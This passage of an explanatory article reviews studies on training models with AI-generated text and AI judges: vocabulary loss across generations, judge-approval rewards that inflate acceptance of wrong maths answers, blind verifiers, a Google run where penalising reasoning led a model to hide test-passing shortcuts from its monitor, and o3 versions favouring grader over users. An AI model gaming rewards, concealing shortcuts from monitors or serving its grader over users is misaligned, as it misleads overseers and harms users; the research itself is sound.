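A word that appears once in 100,000 words has a 37% chance of disappearing in one generation. Its expected frequency doesn't change, but once it disappears, the model cannot produce it again. Riis calls this drift, the population genetics term for random change.

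Longer patterns disappear faster than shorter ones. In an experiment with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, 47% of the vocabulary and 21% of the three-word sequences survived 12 generations in which each new text completely replaced the old one. When the software replaced only a quarter of the text in each generation, 86% of the vocabulary and 72% of the sequences survived.

Riis proves that in these simple models, if the system publishes the text it generates without selection, the collection eventually loses any structure that depends on looking further back than the basic model can. Such structure can persist if selection rewards a quality that requires it. In another experiment with Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter favoured continuations that would not soon lead to an unfamiliar combination of words. This let the model continue for longer from familiar combinations, but made the text more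 repetitive.

Keeping only successful results also discards failed attempts, which Riis notes can be useful for learning to debug programs or search for proofs. If the airline wants to train a rewriter, it should keep each rejected draft with the objection and the accepted revision.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested selection with two real language models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, over ten generations, with 50,000 generated passages per generation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model for each generation, so damage could pass between generations only through the text. They compared keeping every passage, keeping a random 70% and keeping the best 70%. A larger Llama model chose the best passages by testing whether they could support answers to questions, were consistent and could be summarised accurately.

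One measure, separate from the quality filter's own scores, was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For Llama 2, this score started at 0.41 and after ten generations was 0.31 with no filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. Discarding 30% of the passages therefore made little difference by itself, and the benefit came from how the quality filter chose them.

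Without a filter, the rarest quarter of sentence types kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was the fog that delayed us" disappeared before simple statements did. Uncommon irregular verbs also became regular, with "wrung" turning into "wringed" within three generations. Over ten generations, irregular forms declined by 42.7% without a filter and by 15.3% with the quality filter.

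These are old models, and each generation learned only from the previous generation's text. Mixing in human writing should reduce the losses. Guo and colleagues also used a filter that rewarded broad qualities of good writing. A narrow check like the airline's would probably preserve less.

### Verdicts as a training reward

A developer can also reward a model during training whenever the judge accepts its answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. In one experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely.

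Zhou measured the results on 256 other problems, using correct answers that neither the judge nor the training process could see:

| Run | Answers the judge accepted, before and after training | Correct answers, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% |
| 2 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% |
| 3 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% |
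| 5 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% |

In three of the five runs, the judge's approval rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. In those runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no such increase, although they differed only in the random choices made during training. A developer who had tried only one of those two would have missed the problem.

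The accepted errors also misled a different judge, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. In two of the affected runs, it accepted 35% of the wrong answers before training and 62% to 64% afterwards. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval in another experiment, accuracy rose by three points and approval did not become inflated, which shows that the judge's verdicts caused the problem.

The possible damage depends on how often the model is wrong. With g as the share of correct answers, and s and f again as the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong ones, the gap between approval and accuracy is:

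```
approval - accuracy = (1 - g)f - g(1 - s)  ≤  1 - g
```

The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the main experiments by preventing the models from reasoning at length. With Qwen3 4B, approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%, so the gap was close to its maximum. In a test with full reasoning, where the model began with 84% accuracy, the final gap was only about nine points. The reward is therefore riskiest on problems the model usually gets wrong, which also have the most room for improvement.

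Using several judges did not help. Zhou trained a model to satisfy three judges from different developers, all of which had to accept an answer. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%.

A more successful method hid the model's answer from the verifier. The verifier solved each problem itself and accepted the model's answer only if it matched its own. A wrong answer could then pass only if the verifier made the same mistake. Qwen3 4B had accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two affected Gemma runs when it saw them, but accepted only 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved the problems blind. As a training reward, this method prevented inflated approval in all three runs, but it did not make the model better at mathematics. Final accuracy ranged from 21.1% to 25.8%.

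The blind verifier could also use up to 2,048 tokens to reason, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, which may explain some of its advantage. A blind verifier must also be able to solve the problem. In a related test on programming tasks, writing their own solution before assessing an answer made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable but helped larger judges.

The airline's replies have no single correct wording, but some state facts that software can check. A verifier could use the policy and the booking to decide whether the customer qualifies for a refund before seeing the reply, and then compare its decision with the reply. It could not assess the reply's tone this way.

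### Penalties on a model's reasoning

A classifier can also read a model's written reasoning and detect when the model plans to take a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This works only if the reasoning reveals the shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

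If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

Dragan and Popa give this as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A company that needs to monitor reasoning should keep the monitor's verdicts out of the training reward, because otherwise training can remove the evidence the monitor relies on.

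Training can also make a model put its grader's preferences ahead of those of its users or developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers favoured another. Later versions chose the grader's favoured behaviour more often. If the airline trained its chatbot in a similar way, the chatbot might do what it had learned the grader favoured, even when the customer needed something else.
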